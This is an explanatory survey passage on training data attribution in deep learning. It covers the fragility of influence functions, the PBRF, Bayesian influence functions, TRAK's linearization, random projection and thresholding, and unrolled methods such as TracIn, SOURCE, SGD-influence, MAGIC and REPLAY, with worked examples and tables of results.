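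Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how well estimated effects match measured ones. They first trained very small networks on Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, where they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature in every direction, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

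The CIFAR-10 experiment used two test images per network, the one with the highest loss and one with median loss. For each test image, it covered the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Highest-loss query, weight decay | Median-loss query, weight decay | Highest-loss query, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
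| VGG13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On ImageNet, the correlations for two random test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones.

The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence for this than the Iris results. Each entry is based on a single query and 40 training images, and with so few images, two unrelated rankings can easily have a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3. Weight decay helped a lot on Iris, but two of the four CIFAR-10 networks had lower correlations with it.

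The measured effects were also noisy. Basu and colleagues continued training from the trained parameters without the image, for about 5% or 6% of the original training time, rather than retraining from scratch. On ImageNet they then continued training for two passes with no image removed, and the loss on one of the two queries fell by 0.679. They acknowledge that changes like this can hide the effect of removing a single image.

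Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. On MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply when they continued training without one image, a sign that the network had left the minimum near which the estimate holds. They argue that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility. But the correlations still fell sharply as the number of parameters grew in their experiments with larger networks, so their work mainly helps explain Basu and colleagues' result rather than overturning it.

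### What the formula approximates in a deep network

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* gives a more constructive reply. It splits the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes movement away from the trained ones.
- Damping acts like a penalty on moving far from the trained parameters, which retraining doesn't have.
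- The network hasn't converged, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula follows a straight line where the true response is curved.
- LiSSA or another solver finds the inverse only approximately.

The study trained networks on tasks that included digits, CIFAR-10 images and text, and measured each part by how much it changed the outputs. The first three parts, which concern the question being asked, were consistently larger than the last two, which are errors in answering it. More weight decay shrank all five parts, and wider networks had a smaller straight-line error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, the study found no strong relationship with depth.

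The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the quantity that remains when the first three differences are built into the question. It is the set of parameters θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ D(outputs at θ, outputs at θₛ) − ε ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ denotes the trained parameters. D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the predictions on a training image have moved. For classifiers, penalizing D has the same effect as training on the network's own predicted probabilities in place of the labels. The middle term pushes the loss on example i up, with ε = 1/n for removal, and the last term is the penalty that corresponds to damping. With ε = 0 the trained parameters are the exact solution, however early training stopped.

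The study removed 20 random training images, one at a time, from a tenth of MNIST, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three sets of measured changes. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
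| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The last column shows that the approximations estimate the PBRF reasonably well. Researchers still use the PBRF as a reference. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, evaluates estimates for groups of examples against it. But the PBRF describes a small local adjustment to one trained network, so it doesn't show what the classifier would have learned without an image.

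The first column doesn't show that influence functions fail to answer that question, though, because with one training run per image, seed noise could hide a good correlation.

### Why the formula can hold without convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions do predict retraining, provided that the target is the distribution of trained models over seeds. Their argument doesn't require a loss with a single minimum. It follows one training run and asks how sensitive the parameters are, at each step, to lowering the weight of example i. If r denotes this sensitivity and H the Hessian of the average loss, then, averaged over the choice of batch, each step changes it to

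r − η (H r − ∇ℓᵢ)

The sensitivity r stops changing when H r = ∇ℓᵢ, which gives the influence formula, r = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. The calculation still works when the loss has several minima, because the formula describes how the minimum reached by each run would have shifted without the example. Shifting every trained model by r/n therefore gives approximate samples of the models that training without the example would produce.

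In flat directions, H r is zero, so nothing corrects the sensitivity r, and the part of r that builds up there depends on the history of the run. The proof therefore replaces the inverse with a pseudoinverse, which skips flat directions, and shows that r approaches the influence formula plus a remainder in those directions. In a small regression predicting the strength of concrete, the remainder barely affected the outputs.

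Other assumptions of the proof are more demanding. The learning rate must shrink towards zero as training continues indefinitely, the run must converge to a minimum quickly enough, and the example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions at that minimum. In the concrete regression, the correlation between the influence formula and the sensitivity computed step by step reached about 0.9 late in training. The sensitivity is a slope, so it describes the effect of a small change in the example's weight. The proof doesn't cover the error from using that slope to estimate the effect of removing the example completely. This error made the estimate in the three-point regression too small.

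On this view, leave-one-out tests fail mainly because of seed noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked this by averaging over many runs. The predicted and measured effects of removing an example were almost uncorrelated in individual runs, but their averages agreed well. They computed the predictions by differentiating through the whole training run, so the result supports this explanation but doesn't directly test the influence formula.

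Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images whose removal should lower validation loss most, then retrained a Swin transformer, an image network built on attention, without them. Choosing the images by their average scores over ten models improved test accuracy more, on average, than choosing them separately for each model and retraining with the same seed. This agrees with the theory that the formula describes training runs in general better than it describes any one run, although averaging also reduces noise in the scores, which could account for some of the gain.

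The two replies to the fragility objection are largely compatible. The PBRF describes what the formula calculates around a single network that may have stopped early. The distributional argument explains why, after long enough training, such local calculations can together correctly predict the average over many networks.

### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They replace the single set of trained parameters with a probability distribution that favours parameters with low training loss, in proportion to e^(−L(θ)). Differentiating the average output under this distribution with respect to an example's weight gives

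influence of i = −Cov(ℓᵢ, f)

where the covariance runs over parameters drawn from the distribution. If the query's loss tends to be low wherever the training image's loss is low, then giving the image more weight lowers the query's loss too.

In the three-point regression, the slope is normally distributed with mean 23/14 and variance 1/14. The covariance between the slope and the third point's loss is −0.230, so the method predicts that removing the point changes the slope by −0.230, as the ordinary influence function does. The two predictions generally differ when the loss is not quadratic, because the covariance also depends on the loss's higher-order terms.

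For a neural network, Kreer and colleagues start from the trained parameters and take gradient steps with random noise added. A penalty, which serves the same purpose as damping, keeps the parameters near their trained values. At every step they record the loss on each training image and each query, then compute the covariances at the end. The method doesn't use a Hessian, so it works with any type of layer.

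They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9 of about two million parameters. Its score was slightly below EK-FAC's for the largest training sets, though within the margin of error, and slightly above it for smaller sets. Both methods beat a plain comparison of gradients, as well as TRAK computed from a single model.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The networks used to compute the scores were trained for eight passes through the data, but the retrained networks for only one. According to the formula Kreer and colleagues give for the LDS, they ranked the queries within each training subset, whereas the usual score ranks the subsets for each query. Their values are therefore not comparable with other published values, and they partly measure how well a method identifies hard queries. Scores also varied substantially between repetitions with different seeds.

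EK-FAC was around five times faster than sampling in these experiments. Sampling took 400 steps and evaluated all the training images and queries at each one, for a total of about 23 million image evaluations. EK-FAC's fitting phase is short for such a small network, and its results are reused for all 10,000 queries. Sampling compares better when the model is large and there are few queries. On a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, although that comparison didn't include a retraining test.

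The two methods sometimes disagree even on whether a training picture helps or hurts the classifier. For an ImageNet picture of a lemon, Bayesian influence functions indicated that training pictures of oranges help, while EK-FAC indicated that they hurt. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be true at different levels of detail, since oranges may help a network recognize fruit while making it harder to tell one fruit from another. They didn't test this by retraining the network without the oranges.

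## How does TRAK attribute the predictions of an ImageNet classifier?

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) replaces a trained network with a logistic regression, for which leave-one-out effects are easy to estimate, and attributes the regression's predictions. In 2023, Park and colleagues applied it to ImageNet classifiers using 100 trained models, compared with the 30,000 they had used to fit datamodels.

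### Treating the network as a logistic regression

The log-odds f of a network depend on its parameters in a complicated way, but close to the trained values θ* a linear formula is a reasonable approximation:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*)

Here g is the gradient of f at θ*. This linearization turns the network into a regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels. Because the output is the log-odds of the correct class, a single two-class regression covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Treating every pair of classes as a separate problem would take about a million regressions.

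The linear approximation gets worse as the parameters move away from θ*. If f = θ² and θ* = 3, it gives 8.40 at θ = 2.9, where the true value is 8.41, but 3 at θ = 2, where the true value is 4. The approximation also holds the gradients fixed at their final values. Park and colleagues note that networks seem to learn their features quickly at the start of training and change them little afterwards, so TRAK models only the later stage.

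### Compressing the gradients

A standard ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters, so the gradient for each image has 11.7 million entries. TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix P with k columns:

φ = Pᵀg

The projection dimension k was 15,000 for ImageNet and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, this reduces the number of entries in each gradient by a factor of about 780. Each entry of the projection matrix P is drawn either from a normal distribution or from +1 and −1 with equal probability.

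The vectors a = (2, 1, 0), b = (1, 2, 0) and c = (0, 0, 2) show why this roughly preserves inner products. The inner product of a and b is 4, and c has an inner product of 0 with both. We can compress each vector to a single number by multiplying its entries by the same three random signs and adding the results. The table lists the four sign patterns that start with a plus. These cover every case, because reversing all three signs doesn't change the product of any two compressed numbers.

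| Signs | a | b | c | a × b | a × c | b × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| + + − | 3 | 3 | −2 | 9 | −6 | −6 |
| + − + | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| + − − | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Average | | | | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A single pattern gives a poor estimate, but the average over all possible patterns is exactly right. With k independent patterns, the standard error for a and b is 5/√k, or 0.5 for 100 patterns and 0.05 for 10,000. The error depends on k and the vectors' lengths, but hardly at all on their original number of entries, so the method also works for vectors with millions of entries.

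Storing the matrix P for a ResNet-18 would take about 700 GB at four bytes per entry. The software that Park and colleagues released generates the entries as needed, without storing them. On their hardware, this was over 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks.

### Scoring with one Newton step

TRAK then estimates how the regression would change without example i by taking one step of Newton's method from the trained parameters. The score is

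score of i = φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

where the rows of Φ are the compressed gradients of all the training images and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct class of image i. The score is essentially an influence function that uses a Gauss-Newton Hessian.

The factor 1 − pᵢ gives more weight to images that the model has not fitted well. An image with p = 0.5 counts fifty times as much as one with p = 0.99, other things being equal. The inverse matrix divides credit among similar images. If ten training images share a direction that no other image has, each gets a tenth of the credit that a single such image would get. Compression makes the inverse practical. For ImageNet, ΦᵀΦ has 15,000 rows and fits in less than a gigabyte. Without compression, it would have 11.7 million rows and no inverse, because there are fewer training images than parameters.

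But the inverse also undermines the usual justification for the compression. Park and colleagues argue that random projection is safe because gradient descent on a linearized model depends on the gradients only through their inner products. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that approximately preserving inner products does not guarantee accurate scores, because inverting a matrix can greatly magnify small errors. Without damping, the projection dimension k must be at least the number of linearly independent training gradients to preserve the scores for every pair of gradients in the space they span. In a large network this number is usually close to the number of training images, so for ImageNet k would have to be around 1.28 million, 85 times what TRAK used. With a smaller k, no limit on the relative error can hold for every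 pair, though many individual scores may still be accurate.

Damping lowers the requirement. If μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix and λ is the damping, k then has to grow with the effective dimension

Σ μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ)

If a matrix has eigenvalues of 10, 1, 0.01 and 0.001 and the damping λ is 0.1, its effective dimension is 2.0, although it has four independent directions. Damping suppresses the directions with small eigenvalues, so errors in them have little effect. In experiments on digits and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues found that a projection dimension of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension brought the LDS close to the best attainable.

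Projection also introduces an error through the test image's gradient, which can have components in directions where no training gradient has any. These components contribute nothing to the uncompressed score, but projection mixes them with the others and so gives some training images credit they shouldn't have. TRAK's published formula has no damping, but Park and colleagues suggest that a small projection dimension k has a similar effect. That would explain why increasing k eventually lowered the LDS in their tests.

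### Averaging over models

A score from one model reflects that model's seed. TRAK therefore trains M models on different random subsets of the data, draws a new projection matrix for each, and averages the two factors of the score separately:

score of i = [average of φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ] × [average of (1 − pᵢ)]

Training the models on subsets brings TRAK's scores closer to the leave-one-out effect averaged over random subsets, which Feldman and Zhang estimate. Park and colleagues also used subsets to handle duplicates better, since some subsets contain an image without its copy. The Newton estimate strictly applies only to images the model trained on, but TRAK scores every image with every model because this worked slightly better.

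Averaging the factors separately gives a different result from averaging their products. If two models give 2 and 6 for the long factor and 0.1 and 0.5 for 1 − pᵢ, the average of the two products is 1.6, but the product of the averages is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The gap is the covariance between the factors, and training more models doesn't generally remove it. Park and colleagues nevertheless got a higher LDS by averaging the factors separately. The table shows their results from changing one part of TRAK at a time on CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs. The tests of individual terms used a projection dimension of 2,000.

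| Change | LDS |
|---|---|
| None | 0.499 |
| Add the correction for leverage | 0.499 |
| Average the finished scores instead of the two factors | 0.416 |
| Weight each image in ΦᵀΦ by p(1 − p) | 0.403 |
| Leave out the factor 1 − p | 0.391 |
| Average the gradients' inner products before scoring | 0.120 |
| Leave out the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix matters most. The Newton formula includes the weights p(1 − p), but including them lowered the LDS, so the final version of TRAK omits them and is based on trial and error as well as theory. Park and colleagues developed the method mainly on these images of cats and dogs, so the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are a fairer test.

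Using more models also raised the LDS on the same pictures, from 0.096 with one model to about 0.5 with 100.

### Setting small scores to zero

The last step, called soft thresholding, moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount t and sets a score to zero if the move would change its sign. With t = 0.1, scores of 0.30, −0.25 and 0.04 become 0.20, −0.15 and 0. This removes many small errors that would otherwise add up when TRAK sums the scores over half the training set.

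For ImageNet, Park and colleagues chose the threshold t separately for each query so that exactly 1,000 scores stayed nonzero, since a class has about 1,300 training images on average. More than 99.9% of the scores are therefore set to zero, so a zero is not evidence that an image had no effect. Thresholding also shrinks the remaining scores, so their sizes are less reliable than their order. Thresholding improved the LDS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on tasks with two classes, perhaps because a prediction depends on a smaller share of the training images when there are many classes.

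### The 2023 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 for 24 passes through the data and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet for 15. They compared it with datamodels, influence functions and TracIn, which sums the dot products of gradients over several checkpoints. The times are for one A100 GPU and include training the models.

| Data set | Method | Models | Minutes | LDS |
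|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| CIFAR-10 | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
| ImageNet | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet | TracIn | 1 | 76 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet | Influence functions | 20 | over 100,000 | 0.037 |

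On ImageNet, TRAK took about two days and the datamodels took about a year. This supports the claim that TRAK matches datamodels with over 100 times less computation, but only for datamodels fitted to the number of models used here. Park and colleagues say that datamodels can still outperform TRAK with more computation.

The comparison with influence functions is less informative because that baseline used only the gradients of the network's last layer. The LiSSA solver diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to the last layer, its LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.413 to 0.120, with 100 models in both cases. Much of TRAK's advantage may therefore come from using the whole network and many models. The experiment also didn't include EK-FAC, which can use the whole network too.

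Two methods can have a similar LDS and still give different scores. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, Park and colleagues compared how TRAK and datamodels ranked the training images with nonzero datamodel weights. The average rank correlation was only 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models, though the other methods reached at most 0.03. Noise in both sets of scores must account for some of the disagreement.

TRAK does much worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. With 100 models each, its LDS was 0.188 on ImageNet and 0.413 on CIFAR-10. If the predictions and outputs are normally distributed, TRAK puts two random training subsets in the right order about 56% of the time on ImageNet and 64% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50% for guessing.

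Seed noise in the retrained models could explain part of the shortfall, since the test averaged only five seeds per subset. If ImageNet were as noisy as the median CIFAR-10 query that Vary and colleagues measured, removing the noise would raise the score from 0.188 to about 0.24, still well below the uncorrected CIFAR-10 score. Nobody has measured the noise on ImageNet in this way. Heavier gradient compression might also lower the score.

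The highest and lowest scores look plausible. For a test image of a Dutch oven, the most helpful training images were other Dutch ovens and the most harmful were woks.

### Saving on training

Park and colleagues looked for ways to avoid training 100 models to completion. Stopping training early reduces attribution accuracy surprisingly little. The table gives the LDS on CIFAR-10 for 100 models and a projection dimension of 1,000.

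| Passes through the training data | LDS | Share of the LDS after 25 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

TRAK can also use several checkpoints from each training run. With 100 checkpoints in total and a projection dimension of 4,000, the LDS was 0.355 when each checkpoint came from a separate run, 0.350 when they came from 10 runs and 0.329 when they came from 5. This suggests that checkpoints from one run differ enough to replace most of the separate models, although Park and colleagues tested this only on CIFAR-10.

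Neither shortcut reduces the time it takes to compute gradients, because TRAK still processes every image once per checkpoint. The times in the earlier table imply that training an ImageNet model took about 17 minutes and computing its gradients and projections took another 12. Taking 100 checkpoints from 5 runs would therefore save a little over half the total time.

### Retraining without the top-scored images

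The LDS is computed on random subsets of the training set, so Park and colleagues also removed the images that TRAK scored highest and retrained. On CIFAR-10, they looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would flip a prediction, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. TRAK with 100 models did about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models.

*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* reports a similar test on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP represents each image and caption as a vector, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. Matching is a form of classification, in which the model picks the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption, so TRAK can use the sum of the log-odds of these two correct choices as the model output.

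Park and colleagues trained CLIP models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the training examples with the highest scores, retrained the model ten times and measured how far the similarity between the image and its caption fell. They expressed the drop as a fraction of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity in the data set.

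| Examples chosen by | Drop after removing 50 | Drop after removing 400 |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Similarity of CLIP vectors | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| TracIn | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The 400 examples were less than 0.5% of the training set. For a picture of two giraffes captioned "a couple of animals that are walking around the grass", the examples with the most similar vectors all showed giraffes. TRAK's top examples had captions containing "a couple of animals", but the pictures didn't always show giraffes.

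This is good evidence that TRAK finds examples that matter to a particular output, and that its scores remain useful when nearly all the training data is present.

### Which steps preserve the ranking

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error of each step of TRAK mathematically. It compares TRAK's scores with exact leave-one-out effects in two extreme cases. In one, the query is a copy of a training example, so removing that example should have a large effect. In the other, the query is unrelated to all the training examples, so removing any one of them should have a small effect.

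Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of parameters and B the length of the vector of true parameters, which is large in a large model. The true effect is then of order B²/n for a copy and B/n for an unrelated query. The errors compare as follows:

- Linearization can cause an error as large as the effect itself in both cases. The sizes of the scores are therefore unreliable, but large effects stay large and small ones stay small.
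- The error from the Newton step is smaller than the effect by a factor of about √n, so it hardly matters.
- Projection multiplies large scores by about k/d and small ones by only about √(k/d). With k at a quarter of d, large scores shrink to a quarter and small ones to a half, which halves the gap between them.

TRAK can separate strong influences from weak ones as long as k is much larger than d/B², but it doesn't preserve the exact ranking.

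Tong and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier that had 1,800 parameters and a test accuracy of 39%. For each of 100 queries, they ranked 100 training images by the estimated effect of removing them and compared the ranking with the one from exact retraining. The table shows how often both rankings had the same top image, meaning the one whose removal raises the output most, and the average overlap between their top ten images.

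| Steps applied | Same top image, out of 100 queries | Overlap of top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linearization | 74 | 77% |
| Linearization and Newton step | 75 | 77% |
| Both, then projection to 75% of d | 68 | 58% |
| Both, then projection to 50% of d | 44 | 47% |
| Both, then projection to 25% of d | 26 | 34% |

Random choice would find the same top image once in 100 queries, so even the strongest compression kept some useful information.

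The theorems assume that there are fewer parameters than training examples, that the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the model output, and that training has a well-defined minimum. Linear models and networks with one hidden layer can meet these conditions. The ImageNet experiment does not, because a ResNet-18 has about nine times as many parameters as ImageNet has training images. TRAK also compressed the model's gradients to 0.13% of their original length.

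Averaging over several models may partly make up for such strong compression. If TRAK averaged the finished scores, the condition on k would apply to k multiplied by the number of models. For ImageNet, that product is 1.5 million, or 13% of the number of parameters. TRAK instead averages parts of the score separately. Tong and colleagues don't prove the same improvement for this method, but Park and colleagues found that it gave a higher LDS than averaging the finished scores.

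## What is gained by following the whole training run?

Influence functions and TRAK compute their scores from saved parameters, usually those of a finished model. Two training runs on the same data that end at the same parameters get the same scores, even if an image came up early in one run and late in the other. The scores also don't account for changes in the learning rate, and influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem case, a classifier trained on one data set and then on another. The classifier may have partly forgotten the first set, but influence functions can only pool the two sets and assume that it is optimal for both.

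### A training run with three steps

The regression on the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) shows what can go wrong. Suppose training starts with a slope of 0, takes one step on each point in that order with a learning rate of 0.1, and then stops. The slope moves to 0.1, then 0.46, then 1.846. The table shows how the final slope changes if the run skips a point, along with two estimates of that change.

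| Point skipped | Actual change in final slope | Influence function at the final slope | Undoing the point's own step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.006 | 0.060 | −0.100 |
| (2, 2) | −0.036 | 0.242 | −0.360 |
| (3, 6) | −1.386 | −0.099 | −1.386 |

The influence function gets the sign wrong for two of the points and underestimates the effect of (3, 6) by a factor of fourteen. It describes how the least-squares slope would change, but this run did not converge to that slope.

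Undoing a point's own step gives the right answer only for the last point. Skipping (1, 1) leaves the slope 0.1 lower at first, but each later step on a point with curvature c multiplies that gap by 1 − 0.1c. The other two points have curvatures of 4 and 9, so the gap shrinks to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.006. The order of the points also matters, since skipping (3, 6) changes the final slope by −0.972 instead of −1.386 if the run uses the points in reverse.

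In a network, the multiplier at each step is the matrix I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the batch's loss at that step. Methods that follow the training run differ mainly in how they handle these matrices.

### TracIn

TracIn leaves the matrices out. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the fact that the total fall in a query's loss is the sum of its changes at every step. They credit each change to the examples in that step's batch, using a first-order approximation:

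score of i = Σ (ηₜ/b) ∇loss(query) · ∇loss(i)

The sum runs over the steps that used example i, b is the batch size, and both gradients are evaluated at that step's parameters. A positive score means the example lowered the query's loss. In-Run Data Shapley uses the same product with the opposite sign.

Going through every step again for each new query takes too long, so the practical version uses a few checkpoints:

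score of i = Σ η_c ∇loss(query) · ∇loss(i)

Here the sum runs over checkpoints c, and the formula treats every example as if the run had used it once between checkpoints.

TracIn describes the course of training accurately. On a network trained on MNIST, its first-order estimates for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. But dividing up the loss change among training points is not the same as predicting what happens when one is removed. In the three-step run, with the slope as the output, TracIn would assign the points scores of 0.1, 0.36 and 1.386, which add up to the final slope of 1.846. Yet removing (1, 1), whose score is 0.1, changes the slope by only 0.006.

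Pruthi and colleagues consider it less useful to ask what removing an example would do when the training set contains near-copies, because these can hide each other's effects. That is a reasonable argument for dividing credit instead. But omitting the matrices makes TracIn worse at predicting what retraining would do, and probably helps explain its LDS of only 0.056 in Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test.

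TracIn finds wrong labels better than influence functions do. Pruthi and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to the most plausible wrong class. Using only the last layer's gradients, TracIn put more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of its self-influence ranking. Influence functions, also restricted to the last layer, put fewer than half in the first fifth of theirs.

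The experiment also supports using several checkpoints. The checkpoint saved after 30 passes through the data found more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the one saved after 150 passes found more mislabelled trucks, perhaps because the network learned these classes at different times. Checkpoints from the end of training tend to add less, because the loss has levelled off and the gradients are small.

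### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues propose, keeps the matrices but averages them. It divides training into a few segments and treats the Hessian, the gradients and the learning rate as stable within each one. Multiplying K similar matrices I − ηH together gives approximately e^(−ηKH), so a few checkpoints can stand in for the whole run. The estimated change in the output from removing example i is

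∇f(query)ᵀ Σ S_L ⋯ S_(s+1) r_s

where the sum runs over the segments s = 1 to L, and

S_s = e^(−ηKH)

r_s = (1/n) (I − e^(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ ∇loss(i)

with η, K, H and the gradient taken from segment s. The vector r_s is the change that builds up during a segment, and the matrices S describe how much of it survives the later ones.

The table shows both effects in single directions of the parameter space, for a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

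| Curvature | Plain inverse | SOURCE | Inverse with damping of 0.1 | Share that survives another such segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 99% |

In the flattest direction, 100 steps are far too few to reach the minimum, so the undamped inverse Hessian overstates the change a hundredfold. Damping has nearly the same effect as stopping early. With a single segment, SOURCE is approximately an influence function with damping 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps. The damping then reflects how long the model was trained, whereas users otherwise choose it by tuning.

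SOURCE also assumes that the gradients and Hessians at different steps are independent. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that these assumptions let SOURCE factor out products that many steps share, then compute the matrix exponentials from EK-FAC's eigenvectors. As a result, SOURCE estimates an average over possible batch orders within a segment, and the estimate doesn't depend on whether an image came up at the beginning or end of the segment. With C checkpoints, SOURCE takes C times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC.

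The conference version of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* compares SOURCE with TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions, using at most six checkpoints and three segments. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when scores came from one model, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when scores were averaged over ten models. Its advantage was largest for networks trained for only three passes over the data and for networks trained in two stages, where SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods with ten. The extra checkpoints help less for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier trained to completion.

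### SGD-influence

SGD-influence uses the matrix from every step. The name comes from stochastic gradient descent, which is training by plain gradient steps on random batches. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, imagine a second run with the same starting parameters and the same batches, except that example i contributes nothing. To first order, the output changes by

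Σ (ηₜ/b) ∇f(query)ᵀ (I − η_(T−1) H_(T−1)) ⋯ (I − η_(t+1) H_(t+1)) ∇loss(i)

where T is the number of steps, the sum runs over the steps t that used the example, and the query's gradient comes from the final parameters. The formula is exact for the three-step regression, where it gives −0.006, −0.036 and −1.386.

The program starts with the query's gradient, u, and works backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step it takes the dot product of u with the gradient of every example in the batch, adds the results to those examples' scores, and replaces u with u − ηHu. As with conjugate gradients, it never has to store the Hessian. One pass back through the run scores every training example for one query.

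The pass needs a lot of storage because it uses the parameters from every training step. A network with ten million parameters takes up 40 MB, so storing every step of a 2,300-step CIFAR-10 run would take about 92 GB. Hara and colleagues tested the accuracy of their estimates on training sets of 200 examples. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model anyone had used this method on by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. For larger networks, researchers had followed only the last epoch, which leaves out earlier training.

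### MAGIC

MAGIC removes most of this storage and extends the calculation to other optimizers. Ilyas and Engstrom give each training example a weight that multiplies its loss, and compute the exact derivative of the output with respect to every weight. The predicted change from removing a set of examples is then

f(without the set) − f(full data) ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ

where the sum runs over the removed examples and the derivatives hold at full weight.

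Let sₜ be the state of training at step t. It includes the parameters and anything the optimizer remembers, such as averages of earlier gradients. The calculation starts with Δ_T, the gradient of the output with respect to the final state, and repeats two operations from the last step to the first:

contribution of step t = (∂s_(t+1)/∂w)ᵀ Δ_(t+1)

Δₜ = (∂s_(t+1)/∂sₜ)ᵀ Δ_(t+1)

Adding up the contributions gives the derivatives for all the weights. With plain gradient steps, ∂s_(t+1)/∂sₜ is I − ηH, so MAGIC and SGD-influence compute the same thing. MAGIC extends this computation to larger networks and to optimizers that keep information from earlier steps.

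### REPLAY: recomputing instead of storing

The backward calculation needs the training states in reverse order, but training produces them in forward order. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes REPLAY, an algorithm that recomputes the states from saved ones as it needs them. This works only if training is deterministic, so that restarting from a saved state reproduces the same run.

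For a run of 16 steps, the program could save the states before steps 1, 5, 9 and 13. It would then rerun steps 13 to 16 from the last saved state, keeping every state in memory, and differentiate through them in reverse. It would then delete those states and do the same for steps 9 to 12, and so on. In a longer run, it would split each segment further in the same way.

If every split produces k segments, REPLAY needs about 1 + log_k(T) training runs and stores about k·log_k(T) states. The table shows the resulting figures for 4,096 steps and a state of 40 MB.

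| Method | Training runs | States stored | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 1 | 4,097 | 164 GB |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 13 | 24 | 1.0 GB |
| REPLAY, k = 16 | 4 | 48 | 1.9 GB |
| REPLAY, k = 64 | 3 | 128 | 5.1 GB |

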